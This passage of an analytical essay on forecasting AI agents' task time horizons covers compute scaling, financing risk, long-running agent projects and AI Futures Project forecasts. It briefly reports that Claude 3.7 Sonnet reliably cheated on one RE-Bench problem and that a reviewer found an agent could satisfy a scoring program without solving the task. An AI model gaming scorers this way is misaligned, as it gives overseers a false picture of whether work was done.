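More generally, Todd scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected less than happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, as did Todd. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

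So a forecaster who expects a slowdown should have a specific reason to think growth won't continue as it has. Task length is no longer a very good reason. The ambiguity of open-ended work is a better one, because METR's trend comes from tasks that a program can score and would look the same whether or not agents were learning to judge research ideas. Kinniment and colleagues have no doubling time for open-ended work. OpenAI's figures don't show whether growth slows beyond a day, since both of its groups stop at eight hours. Testing that would require OpenAI to publish the same success rates for staff tasks that take a week or more.

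## How far the trend depends on growing compute and investment

Horizon growth could also slow, for every kind of work, because AI companies run short of money or chips. A doubling time in months does not show this risk. Since 2020, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Because compute has grown at a steady exponential rate, the long-run data fit "horizons double every seven months" and "horizons double whenever training compute grows 2.6-fold" equally well. The two rules give different forecasts only if compute growth changes.

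### A model in which compute drives the horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced calendar time with compute. Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for the efficiency of algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

The second is a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

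dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ sets how much extra experiments speed up research, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so in the long run:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

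Algorithmic progress therefore depends on compute too. If a company stopped adding experimental compute, its algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experimental compute are constant shares of all research and development (R&D) compute. This gives their main result:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

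γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, if a company's compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, a seven-month doubling time for the horizon would become 14 months.

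### The test on Llama and Qwen models

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. They inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores and ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute.

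The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the bigger models had too little data to use their compute efficiently. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95% and gave a γ of about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

This is decent evidence for the first equation, though it comes only from 2024 models, and even the best agents that year had horizons under an hour. It doesn't test the second equation, because comparing models with the same algorithms can't show what makes algorithms improve.

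### The projection from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Compared with the simple extrapolation, this delays the projected one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% success, and by seven years at 80% success.

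The delay is longer for the harder target because more of its doublings come after the slowdown:

delay = doublings left when the slowdown starts × (new doubling time − old doubling time)

The 80% target needs 2 to 2.6 more doublings than the 50% one. If those extra doublings take three years longer than before, each takes 14 to 18 months longer, and the new doubling time is around two years. The projection therefore assumes that compute growth falls to about a third of its old rate, which is a sharper slowdown than a halving.

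The delay could be even longer, because the bend at the top of the Llama and Qwen data suggests that γ may fall as compute rises. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

Horizons have since grown faster than these dates imply. GPT-6 Astra reached the one-week horizon in September 2026, well before the slowdown in OpenAI's plan was due. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would also reach one month before 2028, at both 50% and 80% success, so a slowdown on OpenAI's schedule would come too late to delay it. The seven-year figure is relevant only if growth first slows to roughly its old pace.

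### Whether algorithms slow as much as compute

The trend's pace has evidently changed a lot while compute growth stayed about the same, which counts against the model's strict proportionality between the two. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that METR's trend became 40% faster in October 2024. For compute to explain the whole change from seven-month to 3.6-month doublings, its growth would have had to rise from fourfold to about 15-fold a year, but OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Reinforcement learning is a more likely cause, because it changed how much companies got out of a given amount of compute.

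That still leaves open what would happen if compute growth halved. The answer depends on what drives algorithmic progress:

- If experimental compute is all that matters, horizon growth falls by 50%.
- If research staff matter too, and their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year as OpenAI's has, horizon growth falls by about 45%, according to Whitfill and colleagues.
- If algorithms keep improving at the same rate however little compute researchers get, horizon growth falls by about 26%.

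The last figure follows from their estimate that better algorithms have multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 a year, while growth in training compute has multiplied it by about four. Training compute therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the growth, and halving its contribution reduces total growth by about a quarter. The estimate for algorithms is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold a year, so the reduction could be from 14% to 33%.

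AI agents could make up some of the difference by doing research labor. In the version of the model that includes staff, labor has about twice the weight of compute in producing new algorithms. With those weights, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labor would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to compensate. That is very fast for human hiring but perhaps not for agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently doubled about every month.

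AI agents may not be able to make up for a shortage of compute, for two reasons. Agents run on the same chips as experiments, so a shortage of chips also means fewer agents. The formula also lets labor replace compute without limit, but if testing an idea takes a large training run, a thousand more agents proposing ideas won't produce more tests. Whitfill and colleagues' main model is the extreme case of the second problem, with labor making no difference. They say the model would stop applying if AI labor began to drive progress without more compute.

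Google's experience fits the compute explanation better, at least up to October. Google found no significant speedup of its research as a whole, yet Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's own capability trend. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google credited the above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. A company's explanation of its own success is weak evidence, and this one may no longer hold. In late November The News International quoted the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

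### Compute growth in 2026

Compute growth has not slowed so far at the leading companies. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity, up from 0.6 a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasts of five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026 imply another roughly fourfold increase in computing power, since the chips are also improving. These totals include compute used to serve customers, so they don't measure research compute directly, but they are consistent with the path that Whitfill and colleagues assumed for these years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

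An earlier prediction of a slowdown has not come true yet. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and seeing its returns. Companies can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a very large data center takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors who wait for results before committing more money would therefore increase their spending more slowly as projects grow, delaying a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. Epoch estimated at the time that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, and OpenAI's spending has since grown faster than that.

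The supply of chips is a more definite limit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI notes that signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its output. Together they had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world total triples, a 20% share would grow to 40% in two and a half years and over 80% in five.

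After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. If they grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the growth rate would be a third lower, and under a proportional model, a 3.6-month doubling time would lengthen to 5.4 months. To avoid this, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year from a base of about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

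The length of training runs may limit compute growth sooner, though by less. Companies have made their training runs about 1.4 times as long each year, but runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. Epoch AI expects training runs for the leading models to reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies added chips faster.

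### Borrowing and the risk of a sudden stop

Investment could also fall before chips run short. The largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In June, Epoch projected that in the third quarter, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations. Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or run down their reserves.

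The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will more than double their AI-related bond sales in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It puts their total exposure, including leases, guarantees and purchase commitments, at just over $4 trillion (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026).

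The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. It does not forecast that companies will buy fewer chips. The risk to the horizon trend is that a leading AI company could lose access to credit because of trouble elsewhere, even if its own models and revenue were doing well.

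Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Investors agreed to lend nearly $50 billion for data centers and chips that Anthropic will use, under a program Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google-designed chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of that debt, but investors also lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% for the guaranteed debt.

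Both assessments can be right, because supplier guarantees make borrowing easier while Anthropic's revenue grows but are also the sort of circular link that worries the Bank. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose up to $29 billion just as it lost a major customer.

A credit squeeze would probably take a while to affect models. Data centers of a gigawatt or more take about two years to build, and lenders are due to pay out around $24 billion of Anthropic's chip financing by summer 2027. Much of the compute for 2027 is therefore already funded, and a squeeze that year would mainly reduce the compute companies have from 2028 on. Research could suffer earlier if companies short of cash moved chips from experiments to paying customers. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then.

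### What a halving would do to the one-month date

Suppose that compute growth halves on 1 January 2027 and horizon growth responds at once. If the recent trend holds until then, the best 50% horizon will be just over half a work month on that date. The table shows how much the slowdown would delay a work-month horizon under each of the three assumptions about algorithmic progress.

| Target | Date without a slowdown | Delay if horizon growth falls 26% | Delay if it falls 45% | Delay if it falls 50% |
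| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work month at 50% | April 2027 | 1 month | 3 months | 3.5 months |
| Work month at 80% | December 2027 | 4 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| Work year at 50% | May 2028 | 6 months | 13 months | 16 months |
| Work year at 80% | January 2029 | 9 months | 20 months | 25 months |

Halving compute growth would therefore delay the one-month horizon at 50% success only from spring to summer 2027. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon was 17 hours instead of 40, the delay would be about eight months, because more doublings would be left. Both delays are probably too long for a target this near, since companies will have trained many of the models released in early 2027 on compute they already had.

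Ending spending growth entirely would matter more. If training budgets stayed flat, better chips alone would raise training compute about 1.5-fold a year, a quarter of its recent growth rate. Under the proportional model, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to more than 14. The one-month horizon would then arrive in early 2028 and the one-year horizon in 2032, about four years later than on the current trend.

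## Whether month-long work needs an agent that stays coherent for a month

Agents have already finished, in days, projects that would take people months or years, even though current agents lose track of a project well before a month has passed. So month-long work doesn't always require an agent that stays coherent for a month. If a one-month horizon did require that, it would look far off even if compute keeps growing. How far these results generalize depends on whether the work can be divided into parts and whether anyone can check those parts.

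### Four different lengths

People often confuse four lengths:

- Human time is how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR's horizon measures only this.
- Running time is how long the agent works by the clock.
- The dependent steps are the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before.
- Context is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in when it chooses its next step.

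*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and found that researchers often use "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" interchangeably. An agent with a small context can complete a task of many steps by summarizing as it goes, and a model with a huge context may still keep no memory between sessions.

How long an agent runs is a poor guide to its time horizon, because a run can be long without the task being hard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) mentions a simulated vending business in which agents use more than 20 million tokens making simple decisions, and points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. On the coding benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median successful run by the same model with the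 same tools.

### The case for dividing the work

A work month is about 21 eight-hour days, and no person holds all of it in mind. People keep notes, a history of their changes, and tests that fail when something breaks. Colleagues can use these to take over the work, and so can a new session of an agent.

Agents are also faster. At ten times human speed, a month of work takes about 17 hours even if every step depends on the last. Many agents working in parallel can shorten that further, down to a minimum:

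shortest running time = human time of the longest dependent chain / agent's speed relative to a person

If only 40 of the 167 hours of work have to be done in sequence, enough agents working in parallel at ten times human speed could finish the month's work in four hours.

Dividing a project doesn't by itself make success more likely. Suppose a project splits into four equal parts that must all succeed, and METR's curve applies with a β of 1. For a 50% chance of finishing the project, the agent needs an 84% chance of succeeding at each part, which requires a 50% horizon of 221 hours. Doing the project as a single task requires a horizon of only 167 hours. A reliable test lowers the horizon needed, because the agent can discard failed attempts and try again. The table shows the 50% horizon needed for a 50% chance of finishing the month's work, assuming attempts are independent.

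| Attempts allowed (at the whole, or at each part) | Done whole | Done in four parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 167 hours | 221 hours |
| 2 | 69 hours | 63 hours |
| 3 | 43 hours | 35 hours |

With three checked attempts at each part, GPT-6 Astra's reported 40-hour horizon would be enough. Most of the gain comes from testing the attempts and little from dividing the project, though division saves running time and reduces the work lost to each failure. The real gain is surely smaller. Agents usually get the same result when they repeat a task, so a second attempt will often fail if the first did. The table also leaves out the work of splitting the project and putting it back together.

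### The reply that some work can't be divided in advance

Dividing the work suits a thousand one-hour problems, which METR doesn't count as one long task, but not debugging a complicated program, which METR does, because nobody can list all the bugs at the start. However fast an agent works, it has to take the debugging steps in order and remember what it learned from them. If its record of those steps outgrows its context, the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what will matter.

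This is a good reason to treat such tasks as long tasks rather than as collections of separate short ones, but it doesn't show that a single session must hold everything. Chen and colleagues define coherence as actions that stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan. A file can hold that picture, provided agents keep it accurate and act on it. How well they do that is still disputed, and actual projects are the best evidence.

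### A large software port

Bun is a program for running JavaScript. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. *The Rustification of Bun* quotes his estimate that a small team would need a full year to do this by hand. The agents took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at public prices.

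At first the agents undid each other's work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the agents into four groups of 16, each group with its own copy of the code. They then rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days.

If the small team was three people, the port was 6,000 hours of human work, or 150 times GPT-6 Astra's horizon. That doesn't contradict METR's measurement. The old code already specified what each part should do, so most parts could be translated without waiting for the others, and a test suite with a million assertions could check the result. MirrorCode's tasks are similarly well specified.

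Sumner also helped keep the work coherent. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that for most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and had Claude correct the process. The tests also missed some mistakes. Anthropic reports that the new version passed the whole existing test suite before Bun adopted it, but that 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) turned up afterward.

Other large ports suggest that the Bun port is not an outlier. Another Anthropic employee, Mike Krieger, used hundreds of agents to produce a 165,000-line port over a weekend, with eight checkpoints and three rounds of adversarial review. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes an 800,000-line port.

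### Debugging and research over ten days

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov et al., 2026) tested whether written records can replace a long memory. Over ten days, its agent reproduced a published result about when reinforcement learning becomes unstable. A supervising session woke 211 times to read its files, decide what to do next and write its conclusions back to them. It lost its context 47 times and resumed from the files each time. Short-lived workers did the rest of the work in 438 sessions.

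One episode resembled METR's example of debugging. The agent had to train a large model on a single machine. Three worker sessions in a row had ended without a diagnosis, with each training step taking 958 seconds. The supervisor then wrote six ranked hypotheses, each with a prediction, and issued a new instruction every half hour while one worker ran trials and recorded the measurements. Within one session, the time per step fell to 180 seconds. Each trial still depended on the previous one, but no agent had to remember the whole history.

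The campaign shows that a project can last many times longer than any one context. But it is a single success, reported by the system's designers, who did no comparison run without the system. A person also checked in once a day, and the agent escalated 25 questions.

It also wasn't open-ended research, because the agent knew from the published result what success would look like. Without such a target, the hard part is judging which direction is worth a month of work, and better notes probably wouldn't have made the AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless any more useful. Experiments also limit how much time agents can save. A three-day training run takes three days whether a person or an agent starts it, so agents may save much less time on a month of research than on a month of programming.

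### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. Some 10,000 agents worked on it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). According to OpenAI figures quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the proof in 88 hours, with 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours turning it into a form that a computer could check, according to the same figures.

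If all the agents worked throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or 440 work years. But no chain of dependent steps can have taken longer than the 88 hours. If we assume the agents worked at ten times human speed, that is equivalent to 880 hours of human work, or a little over five months. At any plausible speed, the proof needed far less sequential work than one would expect from the age of the problem.

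Nobody could have listed the steps of an unknown proof beforehand, so the agents evidently divided the work as they went. They also seem to have shared results, given how many messages they sent. This weakens the reply, because agents may be able to divide a task after starting it, even if nobody could have planned the division, as long as many of them can follow different leads and drop the ones that fail.

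Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a proof can be checked at the end and a wrong lead wastes only computation. At GPT-6 Astra's public prices, the tokens for this problem would have cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI also had a hint that the effort was worthwhile, since it started after hearing rumors that others had solved two Millennium problems. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had worked on related problems for almost a year with AI tools, including OpenAI's. OpenAI denies having seen their work but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The proof can't be placed on METR's chart because nobody knows how long it would have taken one capable person.

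### Where errors enter long runs

Records only help if they are accurate. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents and trace each failure to its earliest cause. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it showed was another 67% of the run's length. At those proportions, a mistake in a work month would occur on the fourth day and be discovered on the eighteenth.

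In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response fully removed the false belief. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem. Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it after a restore.

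This is a serious problem for the idea that agents can rely on notes to keep a project going, because notes preserve false beliefs just as well as true ones. But the runs were short, mostly a few dozen steps or fewer, and no person checked the AI's annotations. The sample also included only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover.

The annotator judged that an independent reviewer who reads the evidence the workers ignored could address 74% of the failures, more than any other remedy. Nijkamp and colleagues used such reviewers, each starting without the conversation history. In 30 reviews, the reviewers made seven critical findings, including that an agent could satisfy a scoring program without solving the task.

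### What summarizing loses

When the record of a run outgrows the model's context, the harness (the software that gives the model tools and decides what it sees) has to shorten it. Nijkamp and colleagues warn that this can erase facts and constraints without the agent knowing, so they kept everything important in files and let the supervisor read at most 40 lines of any log.

Shortening the conversation history can also help. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared a harness that gives the model the full conversation with one that trims old tool results as the context fills and intervenes when the agent repeats itself or stalls. When context space was tight, the trimming harness did better on all three coding benchmarks. When there was plenty of space, the results were close on two of them. Because the harness both trimmed and intervened, part of the gain may have come from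 breaking the agent out of loops.

The tasks in this kind of test take people hours. Over a month of work, an agent would have to summarize its summaries dozens of times, and a small loss each time could add up. If each summary kept 99% of what mattered, 62% would remain after 47 summaries. Permanent files are meant to prevent this loss.

### How much the harness changes the horizon

Nijkamp and colleagues think the ability to keep going without forgetting belongs to the harness, not the model. Chen and colleagues likewise write that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete, though they list the split between model and harness among the field's open problems.

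For tasks of a few hours, controlled comparisons mostly show little benefit from more elaborate harnesses. In February, METR (2026) compared its own simple harnesses with two commercial ones. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than METR's harness in 50.7% of resampled datasets, about what chance would produce, and Codex gave GPT-5 a longer one in only 14.5%. Allowing Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely changed its horizon.

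Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, most of which take a person one to four hours, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. On the larger set of easier tasks, most differences in success rate between harnesses were within five percentage points. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, a five-point gain would multiply the horizon by about 1.4 (with a β of 1), or half a doubling. A few differences were larger, up to 14 points, but which harness did better depended on the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 0.3% of the variation in outcomes to the harness and 2.7% to the model, though it covers only three models.

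The harness clearly changes how many tokens an agent uses. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task where success rates differed by at most eight percentage points.

The effects are larger on longer computer tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses a manager agent, a worker agent and an auditor agent, and keeps an explicit record of the task's state. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, it raised the share of fully completed tasks from 2.8% to 8.3%, and in another comparison from 20.6% to 35.3%. If METR's curve applied to these tasks with a β of 1, these gains would correspond to horizons 3.1 and 2.1 times as long. At the current pace, horizons take four to six months to grow that much.

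Harnesses may therefore matter more as tasks outgrow the model's context window, but nobody has tested this on work that takes people weeks. A one-time gain of one or two doublings would bring forward the date when agents reach a one-month time horizon, but it would shorten the doubling time only if harnesses kept improving at that rate.

### What a one-month horizon would mean

An agent with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks would probably finish a month-long project in a day or so, and it might lose its context many times on the way.

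The April 2027 date fits self-contained technical projects whose steps depend on one another. It is too late for software that divides easily and comes with good tests, because agents were already doing years' worth of such work in 2026. It may be far too early for research that is hard to check, and longer memory would not fix that.

It also leaves out how much human attention a project takes. Even if Sumner had watched his agents for eight hours on each of the 11 days, he would have spent 88 hours on roughly 6,000 hours of work. A company would accept that ratio, but the agents would still not have replaced him. The hours of supervision per month of work may tell us more about how close agents are to automating research than whether one agent can stay coherent for the whole month.

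## How AI scenario forecasts have used the trend

The AI Futures Project has made the fullest published use of the time horizon trend. In April 2025 its forecasters extended the trend to predict when AI could take over the coding at a leading AI company. Their median dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. By November 2026 they expected AI that could also replace the company's researchers to arrive in 2027. Most of their methods for predicting that date no longer used time horizons.

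*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because the forecasts have long tails, so more than half the probability fell after 2027 even though no other single year was as likely.

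### Extending the horizon to a superhuman coder

Lifland wrote the forecast behind the scenario with Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, and three forecasters from the company FutureSearch. The first of the two methods in AI 2027's forecast extends METR's trend in six steps:

1. Start from the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes.
2. Choose the 80% horizon that a superhuman coder needs.
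3. Choose a doubling time (4.5 months at the median) and a shape for the curve.
4. Add about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough.
5. Subtract about a month, because companies have better models in-house than the ones they release.
6. Shorten the wait to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

The forecasters disagreed most about the second step. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 work months and Lifland's was ten work years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought a six-month horizon on real work would be enough, but that an AI would need a much longer horizon on METR's tasks to reach it.

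The table applies the first five steps to their median inputs, starting in March 2025.

| Each doubling takes | Lifland's probability | Jurkovic's probability | Date for ten work years | Date for 1.5 work months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% | July 2028 | November 2027 |
| The same time | 45% | 50% | July 2031 | March 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last | 10% | 10% | May 2039 | May 2031 |

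Lifland's simulation gave a median of August 2027, almost a year before the earliest of his three dates in the table. The sixth step probably accounts for most of the difference, so his early date depended heavily on an assumption about research speedups that could not be tested with METR's measurements.

He weakened that assumption in May 2025. The original model implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the revised model, each doubling of total research effort adds the same amount of progress, so a constant speedup has less and less effect. This change alone moved the median 13 months later. Combined with smaller changes, it moved the median to February 2029.

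### Adding up the gaps after a benchmark

Lifland trusted the second method more because it involves separately estimating what METR's tasks leave out, instead of requiring a longer time horizon to account for it. The method starts from RE-Bench, the seven eight-hour machine learning problems in METR's task set. The forecasters dropped one problem that models could pass by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated, and used the remaining five.

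The forecast defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, which is better than about 95% of human attempts. At the time, the best AI scored about 0.6, close to the median person's 0.66 after eight hours. An S-curve fitted to past records reached 1.5 in 2026.

An AI at that level would still be far from replacing a company's engineers. The forecasters listed what it would lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, each gap would take to close. These are their medians:

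| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests or other outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
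| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The first row uses METR's trend. At the midpoints of Lifland's ranges, the 80% horizon has to grow from 2.7 hours at saturation to the required 89 hours, which is five doublings. At his rate of three months per doubling, that takes 15 months. The simulation, which also varied the shape of the curve, gave 18 months.

The estimates in the other rows are closer to guesswork. For work without outside feedback, Jurkovic found that agents lagged by seven to 15 months on METR's messier tasks, but he settled on three months, partly because he expected agents with long horizons to have closed much of the gap already. FutureSearch thought that planning without feedback that is easy to get could be the main bottleneck.

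OpenAI's staff tasks provide a rough check on these forecasts. The four middle gaps (codebases, feedback, parallel projects and company-specific skills) are roughly what separates METR's tasks from a company's own work. Lifland's estimates of the time needed to cross them total 12 months, Jurkovic's eight and FutureSearch's 34. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's staff tasks is about an eighteenth of METR's, or 4.2 doublings shorter, which is 19 months at the 4.5-month doubling time the forecasters used. Part of that difference may come from how OpenAI estimated human times, but it still suggests that Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates were too low.

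To turn the gaps into a date, the simulation added them to the saturation date, sped progress up as AI began to help with research, and halved the growth of compute from 2029. The forecasters then adjusted both methods' results for things outside the models, such as geopolitics. Their medians for the superhuman coder, with 80% ranges, were:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
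| Extending the horizon | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmark plus gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All three overall medians were later than the scenario, by between one and six years.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model replaced both methods. It turns the horizon that an Automated Coder needs into a required level of effective compute, then simulates how quickly a leading company gets there. The simulation contains a feedback loop:

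1. Human engineers and AI agents together supply coding labor.
2. Coding labor and experimental compute determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each.
3. The results make algorithms more efficient, with diminishing returns.
4. More efficient algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes the agents better at coding and the loop starts again.

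AI 2027's forecast also included a research speedup, but its forecasters chose the speedup directly and interpolated its values between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. In the new model, the speedup results from the loop, and a shortage of compute for experiments can limit it no matter how many agents are writing code.

With Lifland's median settings and doublings that get easier, the old horizon method gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. The group attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect of automation before the milestone, and about one year each to slower growth in compute and staff, the inclusion of experimental compute, and new parameter estimates. So most of the delay in the forecast in late 2025 had little to do with new evidence about time horizons.

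The loop also determines how fast progress is after the Automated Coder. In the median case, if only AI's research taste were improving, each doubling of the research speedup would take about 20% longer than the last, and progress would not run away without more compute. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got shorter instead.

Both main forecasters moved the model's estimates later to allow for mistakes they had not found. Lifland moved his from late 2030 to mid-2032, and Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030.

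### How the medians moved in 2026

The next table shows the forecasters' overall medians over time. Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with them, first published his own median in August. The last row is for a harder milestone than the other rows.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main reasons for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | mid-2032 | – | new model with weaker research speedups |
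| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – | faster horizon growth, stronger coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | uplift and revenue added as anchors |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

METR's trend was the main reason for the April change. According to AI Futures Project, the forecasters switched to METR's enlarged task set and added three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. They had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to four months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The medians had already moved forward slightly between December and the update, to late 2029 and early 2032, so the update itself moved them by about a year and a half.

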